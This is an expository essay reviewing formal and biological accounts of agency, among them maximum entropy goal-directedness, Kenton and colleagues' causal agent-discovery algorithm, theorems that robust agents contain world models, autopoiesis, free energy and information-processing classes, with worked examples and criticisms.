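Their point about how finely to define goals is stronger. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and the same match can fit both. Similarly, the optimal policy for a goal of four squares in CliffWorld scored 18.9 for the goal its designers gave it and 35.4 for the utility function the search found. MacDermott and colleagues accept that the score depends on which variables one chooses and how finely one divides them. They advise reading MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a given set of variables provides, so a low score may mean only that the observer measured the wrong variables.

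Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the grid. MEG treats the surroundings as a fixed source of chance, but if both mice want the cheese and each watches the other, neither is a fixed part of the other's surroundings. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, so the diagram of who influences whom contains a loop. Game theory offers ways to solve such problems, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A score computed for one mouse alone may therefore leave out the reasoning that would best explain its moves. This does not show that two competing mice lack goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard don't claim that it does.

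Two almost identical policies for a mouse can get very different scores, because MEG averages over the situations that a system actually meets. For example, two policies might agree everywhere except on the first square. One turns left into a region where both would pursue the cheese perfectly, and the other turns right into a region where both would wander. Their scores can differ by any amount. MacDermott and colleagues list this among the measure's limits, along with the need to run many policies in the system's environment and the computation this takes when the environment is large.

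They suggest solving this by deliberately changing the situation, as Zachary Kenton and colleagues do in a rival method. An experimenter could, for example, move the cheese, block a corridor, or put a reward at the other exit. A goal that the system really has should still predict its behaviour after the change, while one that merely happened to fit should not. Measuring agency then involves finding out both how well a goal predicts the behaviour and how the behaviour would change if its consequences did.

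## Agency as adjusting to the consequences of action

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would probably choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The definition excludes things whose behaviour fits a goal only by accident. For example, a rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe as well as a valve would, but it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

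They offer this partly as an improvement on Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices. That method uses only what a system actually does, so it may wrongly classify the rock as an agent. It also works poorly for very simple choices. A single choice between left and right takes only one bit to record, and describing it in terms of a goal can't make the record shorter. But one can still ask whether the system would choose differently if the choice had different effects.

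### Variables and the mechanisms behind them

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (*D*), ends up in a square (*X*), and receives a utility (*U*) of 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it heads left, the probability is 0.30.

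*D*, *X* and *U* are object-level variables, which take a new value on every run. Each has a mechanism variable, which determines how its value is set. The mechanism for *D* is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism for *X* is the slipperiness *p*, and the mechanism for *U* is the cheese's placement *q*.

An experimenter can intervene on either kind. Lifting the mouse into the left square on one run changes *X*, but the mouse has no chance to adapt. Altering the ice for every run changes *p*, and the mouse can learn about the change and revise its rule.

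Suppose the new ice makes *p* = 0.25, so that the mouse usually slips. Heading right then yields cheese with probability 0.30, and a mouse that learns this will start heading left. Moving the cheese instead, so that *q* = 0.1, has the same effect. If the experimenter makes both changes, heading right is best again. In general, the probability of getting cheese is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) higher for heading right than for heading left, so the best choice depends only on whether *p* and *q* are on the same side of one half.

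In the causal model, ordinary arrows run from the mouse's choice to its position and on to the cheese. The arrows between mechanisms run the other way, from the ice and the cheese's placement to the decision rule. These reversed arrows represent an action done for the sake of its consequences. The mouse learned its rule on earlier runs, so nothing travels back in time.

### The discovery algorithm

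Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into a procedure for finding agents by experiment.

1. **Choose the variables.** The experimenter needs a way to measure and to set each variable and each mechanism.
2. **Find the arrows.** For every pair, hold everything else fixed, vary one and see whether the other changes. For the mouse, this yields the ordinary arrows and the two arrows into the decision rule.
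3. **Separate ends from means.** Take an arrow from one mechanism to another, such as from the cheese's placement to the decision rule. The arrow is "terminal" if it passes two checks. The rule must still respond when the experimenter cuts the first variable off from everything it affects, and must stop responding when the experimenter cuts the choice off from everything it affects. The arrow from the cheese's placement passes both. The arrow from the ice fails the first, because once the mouse's position makes no difference to getting cheese, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice.
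4. **Label the variables.** A terminal arrow starts at the mechanism of a utility and ends at the mechanism of a decision. The mouse's choice is therefore a decision, the cheese is its utility, and its position is only a means. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent. If there are no terminal arrows, there are no agents.

The procedure can also find several agents in one system. In a common design for learning systems, an "actor" chooses actions using the predictions of a "critic", which estimates how much reward each action will bring. The procedure labels both as agents because the actor adapts to the critic's predictions and the critic adapts to how rewards actually arise. Kenton and colleagues show that if a diagram treats only the critic as an agent, an analyst would wrongly infer that the system is not trying to influence the reward.

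They prove that the algorithm recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. Agents always choose optimally, even after an intervention, and they break ties consistently. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from those of other agents. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. Finally, only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows leading into them. This last assumption excludes any non-agent that adapts to its own effects. The theorem therefore shows that the algorithm finds the things that fit the definition, but not that the definition is right.

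The algorithm can go wrong when its assumptions fail. For example, it merges a person and a robot assistant into one agent if they share a single utility.

### Stones, thermostats and trained networks

A falling stone fails the test, although it can get the maximum MEG. If a lift carried every stone that landed back to the top of a tower, stones would still fall just as before, so they don't fall in order to end up low.

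A thermostat also fails, even though it corrects errors and so has a purpose on the 1943 account. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler and leaves the thermostat unchanged. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches the cooler on, the room gets colder, and the cooler stays on. The thermostat responds to the temperature, but not to a change in how its action affects the temperature.

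The same distinction applies to the Go-playing network with fixed parameters. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the network would keep playing for more. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a trained policy is generally not an agent once training has ended. An exception would be a system that can pick up the change from its ordinary inputs, as a language model sometimes can from its prompt.

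These verdicts change if the system includes the process that created it. Engineers would have wired the thermostat the other way round if they had known that the device it controlled would cool the room, and retraining under the new rules would have produced a different Go player. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, and do the same for the network and its training. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. One could treat a bacterium similarly. If sugar became poisonous, a cell with a fixed swimming rule would still swim toward it, but its descendants might evolve a different rule.

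An object passes the test easily if the process that created it is counted as part of the system. A plumber who cuts a rock to fit a pipe would have cut it differently for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together are an agent, but only because the plumber is one. Much the same is true of a thermostat and its engineers. Evolution and automated training are more interesting because they adapt their products without containing any obvious agent. Even in these cases, the adaptation that the test detects is in the process, and a further argument is needed to show that the product has a goal of its own.

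### Choosing variables and running the experiments

The algorithm identifies which variables are decisions and which are utilities, but a person has to choose the variables and say which are mechanisms. If the modeller leaves out the cheese, the mouse will seem to want to be on the right for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues accept that their labels depend on the choice of variables, which is part of the later dispute about observers. They advise modellers to use only variables they know how to measure and set, and to avoid pairs in which a value of one logically rules out a value of the other. A defender can add that once the variables are in place, experiments determine the labels.

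Many of the experiments are impossible to run. Researchers cannot rerun evolution or reverse the effect of interest rates on an economy to see whether the central bank adapts. The subject also has to find out about the change, since a mouse with no chance to learn about the new ice would look as unresponsive as the rock.

Kenton and colleagues reply that experiments on software are often easy to run, and that thought experiments can help with other systems. Thought experiments are weaker evidence because they rely on a prior view of how the system works. A better reply is that finding an agent requires far fewer than the full set of interventions. If a single change in consequences leads a system to revise its policy, the algorithm can identify the decision, though with some risk of a false positive. Failure to adapt is harder to interpret, because the system may not have detected the change,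 or the change may have been irrelevant to its goals.

Another objection is that the definition gives only a yes or a no, whereas a cat seems more of an agent than a thermostat. In an essay for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues answer that adaptation comes in degrees. It can be fast, as when a person who feels cold puts on a coat, or slow, as when a species evolves warmer fur. It can also be more or less effective, which one can measure by comparing performance with and without the change. An agent is more robust if it adapts to more changes in its environment, and more retargetable if it adapts to more changes in its goal. The essay describes these quantities but gives no formula that combines them.

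### What an adaptable agent must know

An agent that adapts to many different changes seems to need a model of how its world works. People often cite a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby for this idea, summarizing it as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that the theorem shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. The function could be trivial, such as always doing the same thing.

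Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result about robustness. In their setting, an agent observes some features of its environment and makes one decision. An experimenter intervenes on the environment's variables, singly or in random mixtures, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent must do well after every such change. Richens and Everitt also assume that some change in the environment would alter the best policy, and that the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that its utility depends on. For almost all such tasks, the optimal policies alone are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences the utility, including which variables cause which and with what probabilities.

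*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* gives the intuition that, to keep its utility high despite disturbances, an agent must know how the immediate causes of that utility work, how the causes of those causes work, and so on.

The proof relies on finding the exact mixture at which the agent's best decision changes. Suppose a drug adds one unit of health for patients who have a disease and removes one unit for those who don't. The doctor cannot test for the disease, but 80 per cent of patients have it, so the doctor should prescribe the drug. Then the doctor learns that someone has already cured a random fraction *r* of the patients. The share who are still ill is 0.8 × (1 − *r*), which falls to one half at *r* = 0.375, and beyond that point a good doctor stops prescribing. An outsider who sees the switch at 0.375 can calculate the original share of ill patients as 0.5 ÷ (1 −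 0.375) = 0.8. If preventing everyone from smoking moves the switching point, then smoking affects the disease.

For agents that are slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall in utility, and the model may miss weak causal links. The converse also holds, because an accurate causal model is enough to calculate good policies for all these changes. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions alter their environment, such as a robot that moves things around a factory.

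Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar theorem about agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent always sees the current state and follows a deterministic policy. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If an action leads from one state to another with true probability *P*, an observer can use the agent's policy to calculate an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

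|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For *P* = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.065 when *n* is 101, and about 0.02 when *n* is 1,001.

The proof gives the agent an either-or goal. Suppose the agent must try the same action from the same state 100 times. It can aim for at most *r* successes or for more than *r*, and its first move commits it to one of these. If the action works with probability 0.75, aiming for more than *r* is more likely to succeed when *r* is 74 or lower, and aiming for at most *r* is more likely to succeed when *r* is 75 or higher. By varying *r*, an observer can see where the agent's first move changes and infer that the probability is about 0.75.

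Richens and colleagues tried this on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The two theorems correspond to robustness and retargetability, and Richens and colleagues show that robustness requires more knowledge than retargetability. An agent can pursue any goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other, but it needs to know this if someone may intervene on one of them.

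### What the theorems leave open

The theorems do not show that every agent has a world model. The mouse on the ice is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, but someone who sees it go right learns only that *p* and *q* are on the same side of one half. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the next state doesn't need to know any of the probabilities, only which action is best.

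*How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?* calculates this amount for agents with a single reward to maximise. An observer who starts with no idea how the environment works gains |*S*| × log₂|*A*| bits of information about it from seeing the optimal policy, where |*S*| is the number of states and |*A*| the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas specifying the environment's transition probabilities exactly would take infinitely many.

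The theorems also do not show that an agent uses a model to plan. Richens and colleagues say that their result concerns the information in the policy, not how the agent uses it. An enormous table listing the right first move for every either-or goal would satisfy the theorem without simulating the world.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly, provided δ is below one half. At one half, the agent could toss a coin for its first move and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between *r* successes in a row and *s* failures in a row.

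The extension covers agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings. Oddly, the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states and the agent can achieve one without knowing it. There is also no time limit, so after the first move, wandering at random works as well as any plan. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, the theorem would fail, because the agent could succeed without knowing the underlying probabilities. Cifuentes suggests that a penalty for delay might also make it fail. A "world model" in this sense may therefore amount to little more than knowing which of two outcomes is more likely.

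### Whether an action comes from within

A clock's hands move because of what happens inside the clock, and a weathervane turns because of the wind, but neither adjusts to the consequences of its movement. Being the source of one's own action is therefore separate from adaptation. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) measured the extent to which simulated creatures, called animats, were the source of their own actions.

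An animat's brain has at most eight on-off nodes: two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes. The animat moves left or right along the bottom of a grid to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. Juel and colleagues evolved 50 populations of 100 animats for 30,000 generations in each of three conditions:

- **Baseline:** catch blocks of width 1 and avoid blocks of width 3, using two sensors.
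- **One sensor:** the same task with only one sensor.
- **Hard task:** catch widths 1 and 4 and avoid widths 2 and 3, using two sensors.

For each action, Juel and colleagues looked one step back to find which node states caused it. They measured the strength of each cause in bits, by how much knowing the motors' state raises the probability of the earlier state, beyond what the separate parts of those states explain. In one move to the right, an active sensor and an active hidden node caused the left motor to stay off, with a strength of 1.415 bits. One sensor and two hidden nodes caused the right motor to switch on, with a strength of 0.415 bits. The same three nodes also caused the joint state of the two motors, adding another 0.415 bits. Juel and colleagues split each strength equally among the nodes involved, so the hidden nodes account for about 1.26 of the 2.25 bits.

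With one sensor, 11 of the 50 populations reached a success rate of 80 per cent, compared with 49 in the baseline condition and 48 in the hard task. In the successful one-sensor populations, hidden nodes accounted for a larger share of the direct causes than in the baseline. The animats seem to have made up for the missing sensor by relying on memory. In the hard task, the hidden nodes' share stayed close to the baseline, but each action's causes were spread over more nodes.

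Juel and colleagues then traced the causes of those causes back up to 15 steps. The causal chains were stronger, longer and more complex in both harder conditions than in the baseline. The hidden nodes' share was again higher only in the one-sensor condition. These differences would have been hard to see from the wiring alone, because the density of connections into the motors hardly varied between conditions.

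This measure can disagree with Kenton and colleagues' test. An animat's wiring does not change during its life, so if someone swapped its motors, it would keep following the old rule and miss its blocks. Only the evolving population would adapt. A system can also have a high share of internal causes without having a goal, like the clock. The results for longer chains are also uncertain, because philosophers disagree about whether the cause of a cause is always a cause of the final event.

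Juel and colleagues also decided in advance which nodes belonged to the animat, and a different boundary would have changed what counted as internal. They suggest that a stricter definition would require an agent to set and maintain its own causal borders.

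## Agency as the activity of a self-maintaining system

*Multiscale integration* describes how a living cell forms in a soup of molecules by assembling its own boundary, which it must keep rebuilding or it will decay and disperse. Many biologists and philosophers think agency begins with this activity.

The best argument for basing agency on self-maintenance is that a self-maintaining system has goals of its own. A bacterium that keeps swimming away from sugar runs out of energy, can no longer repair itself and dies. Some outcomes are therefore good or bad for the bacterium, regardless of who is watching or what anyone wants from it. A thermostat's goal, by contrast, comes from its designer or owner, and the thermostat is unharmed if it lets the room freeze.

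The argument also gives a reason to dismiss the goals an observer can always invent for a falling stone, since the stone doesn't need to reach the ground to remain a stone.

### How a cell makes the things that make it

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-making. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces both the components that carry them out and the boundary that holds those components together. In a cell, enzymes build the fatty molecules of the membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes and their raw materials from drifting apart, so the enzymes can go on building.

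The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio describe this circle in terms of constraints. A constraint channels a process while staying almost unchanged, as an enzyme does when it speeds up a reaction. The enzyme eventually wears out, and the cell must make another. Organisational closure means that the constraints a system needs depend on one another for production and repair. The cell is still open to matter and energy, since it takes in sugar and releases waste.

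Closure requires more than a feedback loop. A thermostat and its heater form a feedback loop, but they can't make a new sensor when the old one breaks. A candle flame comes closer, because its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but it can't make a new wick. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) adds a form of closure that involves symbols. A DNA sequence specifies something only because the cell has machinery that reads it, and the DNA helps to specify that machinery.

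They also point out that many theories of life include some version of closure, even though the theories differ in their origins and mathematics. This is good evidence that closure is a real feature of cells, but it doesn't show that closure makes something an agent. A cell could rebuild itself without doing anything about its surroundings.

### From autonomy to open-endedness

López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore treat closure as the groundwork for agency and distinguish four conditions.

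| Condition | What the system does | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Produces and maintains the constraints it needs to continue | A whirlpool, which has order but doesn't make its own constraints |
| Goal-directedness | Tends toward states that keep it viable, and compensates for disturbances | A system that merely settles into equilibrium or has a goal from outside |
| Agency | Uses its own anticipatory organisation to change how it interacts with its environment | A regulator whose sensors, variables and targets someone else fixed |
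| Open-endedness | Remakes what it can sense, what it can do and what counts as success | A learner that only adjusts settings within a fixed set of possibilities |

A cell can anticipate in this sense without picturing the future. When sugar levels fall, it swims elsewhere before it begins to starve, and this affects its later survival. López-Díaz and Gershenson emphasise that the cell produces and maintains the organisation that makes this response possible. A thermostat may also act on a prediction, but its makers supplied both the prediction rule and the reason for having one.

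To find out which conditions depend on which, López-Díaz and Gershenson delete relations from a diagram of a complete cell. The diagram, based on work by the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, shows how a cell makes and assembles its parts. They add a pathway from external signals to internal signals to responses. Without that pathway, the system maintains itself but cannot adjust how it interacts with its environment, so it is autonomous but not an agent. If the separate genetic instructions are deleted instead, the system's materials still shape what happens next, but it has much less room to revise its own organisation.

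Further deletions split the diagram into two fragments. In one, earlier products affect later reactions, which gives the system a kind of memory without closure. In the other, two processes help maintain each other, which gives it minimal closure. One diagram ranks above another only if it contains all of the other's relations and more. Neither fragment meets this condition, so neither ranks above the other, which is why López-Díaz and Gershenson call the order partial. They insist that the order is not an evolutionary history or a ranking of organisms.

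The four conditions, however, form a single line on what the paper calls the "focal biological route". Most exceptions fall outside that route. A virus can replicate, but it needs a host to make the machinery, and a machine can pursue a goal without being autonomous. Whether the line is right depends on the claim that a system's own goals require closure, which is built into the diagrams without proof.

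### Testing for closure and anticipation

López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a six-step test for closure. An experimenter studying a bacterium's movement toward food would:

1. state the phenomenon, the timescale and the supposed boundary of the system;
2. separate the slower structures, such as receptors, from the faster processes they channel;
3. map which parts produce, repair or regulate which others, and record everything that comes from outside;
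4. disturb each supposed constraint and check for the specific effect that the map predicts, while controlling for general damage;
5. remove or block a constraint and see whether the cell restores or replaces it;
6. repeat the analysis with other reasonable boundaries, timescales and ways of dividing up the system.

They also offer several provisional measures. The Semantic Closure Index estimates how far a system makes its own "interpreters", the parts that turn signals into consequences. Each interpreter *i* has a weight *W*_i for its importance to the system's survival:

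SCI = Σ *W*_i × internal_i × functional_i / Σ *W*_i

The term internal_i is 1 if the system maintains part i itself and 0 otherwise, and functional_i is 1 if disturbing the part disrupts sensing or control. Suppose a synthetic cell relies on three functional parts with weights 3, 2 and 1. If it makes the first two and an experimenter supplies the third, its score is 5/6, or about 0.83. An ordinary thermostat scores 0 because a factory made its sensor, but its score rises if the boundary includes the factory. Similarly, the thermostat in Kenton and colleagues' test became part of an agent once they included its designers. The last step of the closure test is meant to detect this dependence on the boundary.

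Another measure, Measurement–Control Complementarity, averages how much information present sensing gives about later action and how much present action gives about later sensing. Both calculations account for the system's internal state and viability. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that an engineered controller could score highly, so they treat the result as evidence of agency only alongside the other measures.

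The Anticipatory Modulation Index measures how much a system's internal states improve predictions of its actions. An experimenter first predicts the actions from the system's current inputs, surroundings, history and viability, then predicts them again after adding internal variables that seem to anticipate the future. The index is the reduction in average prediction error. If the error falls from 0.6 to 0.4 bits, the index is 0.2 bits.

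This version fails when the recorded history is complete enough to determine the internal state, because adding that state then cannot help an ideal predictor, even if the system relies on it for every action. López-Díaz and Gershenson also give a version that leaves the history out of the baseline and predicts future viability instead of action. It also requires that disrupting the internal state impair later adaptive action more than a comparable disturbance elsewhere does. This is a better test because it can distinguish a state that guides behaviour from one that only correlates with it.

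They have not yet applied these measures to real systems, but they predict, for example, that artificial vesicles which grow and reproduce without any biological parts will show little semantic closure or anticipation. Another test would be to disrupt the calcium oscillations of the slime mould *Physarum*, a single cell that coordinates its movements without nerves, and see whether this impairs adaptive movement even when the food gradient remains. Similar results from flames, fixed controllers and living cells would count against the theory.

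### Markov blankets and free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston starts from a statistical boundary, called a Markov blanket, instead of from self-production. The blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once you know the state of the blanket, knowing the state of the outside gives you no more information about the inside. The blanket has sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. In a cell, the surface can serve as the sensory states, and the protein filaments beneath it, which change the cell's shape, can serve as the active states.

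In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) gives what he calls a heuristic proof that any system with such a blanket will appear to maintain itself if its long-run averages settle down. Random disturbances constantly push the system away from the states where it spends most of its time, so for it to keep spending most of its time there, its average motion must carry it back. The inside of the system has no direct access to the outside, so its part in this motion can look like a response based on beliefs about hidden causes.

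The quantity that such a system appears to minimise is its free energy, which here is a measure of information, not of heat or work. In simplified form, with *s* for what the system senses and *x* for the hidden state outside,

*F* = −log *p*(*s*) + *D*[*q*(*x*), *p*(*x* | *s*)]

The first term is surprise, which is higher for less likely sensations. The second measures the gap between *q*, the probabilities one can read into the system's internal state, and the correct probabilities given what it senses.

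Suppose, as an invented example, that a cell senses plentiful sugar seven-eighths of the time. Sensing scarce sugar then carries a surprise of 3 bits. A scarce reading means a 90 per cent chance that the cell has drifted away from its food, but the cell's internal state corresponds to a chance of only 50 per cent. This gap adds about 0.74 bits, so the free energy is about 3.74 bits. Correcting the internal estimate to 90 per cent removes the gap and lowers the free energy to 3 bits. Swimming back to plentiful sugar then reduces the surprise to about 0.19 bits. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) describes the first kind of change as perception and the second as action.

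Deriving the cell's "preference" from what is usual for it is a problem because the same reasoning applies to a pendulum. If a cell that is usually in sugar counts as expecting sugar, then a pendulum that usually swings in step with its neighbour counts as expecting to do so. Kirchhoff and colleagues concede that their description covers coupled pendulums. López-Díaz and Gershenson add that power grids and candles may also fit a steady-state description of this kind. Friston had excluded the candle flame, arguing that gas escaping from its surface destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once. If this argument works, it is because the flame lacks a lasting boundary, so it doesn't exclude pendulums, which have one.

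Kirchhoff and colleagues answer by distinguishing "mere" from "adaptive" active inference. The pendulum responds only to its present input. An adaptive system can change how it interacts with its environment, because its model extends over time and lets it choose among possible actions by their likely results. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) describes this choice using expected free energy, which depends on the agent's predictions and preferences. The agent is more likely to take courses of action with lower expected free energy.

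This distinction excludes pendulums but not chess programs, which select moves by their likely results yet do nothing to maintain themselves. If adaptive inference is enough for agency, agency need not begin with life. Otherwise, something besides the blanket and the inference must explain what the living system adds.

Other work on free energy handles the breadth of the theory differently. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) separates inert particles, which have no active states, from active ones, and allows claims about inference only for the latter. *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems* (2021) instead accepts a continuum. It treats a rock as making choices of a sort, though not ones that interest humans. That makes the theory consistent but leaves it without a clear answer to what separates agents from everything else.

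*Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* defines a "thing" as something that has a Markov blanket. But a blanket is a pattern of statistical dependence in a model, and it does not explain what built the cell's membrane or why losing it matters to the cell. López-Díaz and Gershenson think biologists should first establish closure by experiment and only then use blankets to describe the system's exchanges with its environment. This order seems right if the aim is to explain intrinsic goals, since a blanket can separate two parts of a machine just as well as it separates a cell from its surroundings.

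### Three classes of information processing

It may be possible to find a precondition for agency without asking whether a system maintains itself. *A quantifiable information-processing hierarchy provides a necessary condition for detecting agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) instead looks at how a system transforms its input and whether the transformation changes with experience.

- **Class I** systems react without memory: *R*(*t*) = α(*t*)*I*(*t*) + ε(*t*). The gain α may vary over time, but not because of the input. Anyone who knows the gain can recover the input from the response, apart from the error.
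- **Class II** systems apply a fixed transformation *T*, which may depend on internal states that record past inputs: *R*(*t*) = *T*[*I*(*t*)] + ε(*t*). The transformation can lose information, so the input may be impossible to recover.
- **Class III** systems change the transformation itself: *R*_t = *T*_t[*I*_t] + ε_t and *T*_(t+1) = *G*(*T*_t, *R*_t). The rule *G* uses the latest response to update how the system will treat its next input.

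Kagan and colleagues propose that Class III processing is necessary for agency, but they do not claim it is sufficient. They illustrate the classes with three simulations.

The first is a "thermostatic switch" that multiplies its input by one of two gains. It responds immediately, and earlier inputs do not affect its response.

The second is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has previously received. An internal state η, running from 0 to 1, sets the resistance between a high and a low limit:

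resistance = *R*_off(1 − η) + *R*_on η

Voltage drives η up or down, and η gradually returns to zero when there is no voltage. When Kagan and colleagues plotted the current against a regularly alternating voltage, they got a loop instead of a line, because the component had memory and the same voltage produced different currents depending on the earlier voltage. The loop retraced itself in each cycle, so the component's response did not change in any lasting way.

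The third simulation adds slow adjustments to the memristor. The applied voltage becomes *V* = *Au* + *b*, where *u* is the external input, *A* is the device's sensitivity and *b* is an offset. Running averages of the device's internal activity adjust *A* and *b*, partly by comparing that activity with target values. This time the loop shifted from cycle to cycle. When the input frequency rose from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, the adaptive device's gain increased markedly after about 30 seconds, whereas the ordinary memristor's gain levelled off. With a square-wave input, the delay between input and response grew over time in the adaptive device, but stayed constant in the ordinary memristor and at zero in the switch.

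The simulations show three distinguishable patterns of response, but the examples given for the classes do not fit them well. Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II. Bang-bang control means switching between two extremes, which is what an on/off thermostat does.

Kagan and colleagues' two criteria, memory and recoverability, give different answers for the most familiar example, a simple thermostat. A thermostat that turns the heat on below 19 degrees and off above 21 has memory, because at 20 degrees its heater may be on or off, depending on which limit the temperature last crossed. It therefore belongs in Class II. A simpler thermostat that turns the heat on below 20 degrees and off above it needs no memory, but it still doesn't fit the Class I equation. It turns the heat on at both 15 and 18 degrees, so nobody can recover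 the temperature from its response. Kagan and colleagues also explicitly list thresholds among the things that a Class II transformation can apply.

The simulated switch avoids this problem only because it works like a timer rather than a thermostat. A separate timing signal turns its gain up and down, regardless of the input.

The line between Classes II and III is also unclear. Kagan and colleagues say the ordinary memristor has a fixed transformation because the equations and parameters that govern its changing state stay the same. But the equations that adjust the third device's sensitivity and offset also stay the same. If *A*, *b* and the running averages count as internal states, the third device is a Class II system with more memory, some of it slow. There is a similar problem with recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next. Kagan and colleagues list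 them in Class III, but once training ends, such a network can have changing internal states and a fixed rule.

The classification therefore depends on what the modeller calls a state and what they call part of the rule. This is hard to reconcile with what Kagan and colleagues insist on, that agency should not depend on an observer's frame of reference. It also limits what Class III can show about intrinsic goals. The adaptive memristor changes its response, but its designers chose the target values, and missing them does not harm it.

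### Whether the definition rules out machines

The most serious objection to tying agency to life is that it seems to rule out machine agency by definition. If only living things can have goals of their own, nothing a machine does could count as evidence of agency. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) come close to this position in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* They think machines are unlikely to develop even minimal intrinsic agency, and they regard any apparent agency in a machine as a reflection of the people who made it.

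López-Díaz and Gershenson reply more convincingly that their condition concerns how a system is organised, not whether it is made of living material. A nonliving system could be an agent if it regenerated its own constraints, had its own norms of viability and anticipated changes in its environment. They say a trained language model does not meet this standard on its own, because it doesn't make or maintain its hardware, energy supply, sensors or means of acting. But the model could be part of a larger system that did meet it, and the larger system would then be the candidate for agency.

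This makes the question about machines an empirical one, but only for someone who accepts the standard. A critic can still ask why a goal must be tied to self-maintenance to belong to the system that pursues it. People adopt goals that have nothing to do with staying alive, such as winning at Go, and sometimes give up their lives for a cause. A defender can say that these goals grew out of a more basic concern with survival. But once a goal can be someone's own without serving their survival, the defender needs a further argument to show that a machine without such a concern could have no goals of its own. Self-maintenance explains well how a bacterium can succeed or fail, but it has not been shown to be the only possible source of success and failure.

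### Biologists' doubts

The other main objection is that agency adds nothing to biology. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, argue that natural selection already explains why organisms behave as if they had goals. Bacteria that swam toward food left more descendants, so bacteria now tend to do it, and physiology explains how. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that people, and perhaps some other animals with complex nervous systems, also have goals in a psychological sense, but they see no third kind of goal shared by yeast, ferns and mammals.

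They also doubt that anyone could detect such a goal. Organisms reliably stay close to the ground and die, but few would call either a goal. Saying that the body has the goal of healing a wound doesn't help explain why the wound heals, since one infers the goal from the healing and cannot use it to predict when healing will fail. An account based on clotting, inflammation and cell growth can explain why healing failed.

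One of their examples is especially hard to explain on the self-maintenance view. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they develop anaemia, internal bleeding and liver damage, and die soon after the breeding season. Males that researchers kept from mating lived longer. If an animal's basic goal is to maintain itself, this behaviour is a failure, but natural selection easily explains it as a way to leave more offspring. A defender could say that the self-maintaining system is the lineage, but then the individual animal is no longer the source of the goal.

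Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, objects that DiFrisco and Gawne's target is too broad. He agrees that anyone who claims that neither mechanisms nor selection can explain agency should have to meet a high standard of proof. Theories of closure need not make that claim. DiFrisco and Gawne distinguish these theories from their main target because they define agency through cellular processes that biologists can explain without mentioning agency. They object that such theories therefore don't need the word "agency".

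López-Díaz and Gershenson offer their tests as an answer, and the tests do make some claims about agency refutable. Their account of a cell would be wrong if the cell could not restore its receptors, or if disrupting its internal states had no specific effect on how it adapted. But these are ordinary experiments on mechanisms, so a critic could accept every result and still prefer to say only that the cell maintains itself and uses internal states to guide its movement.

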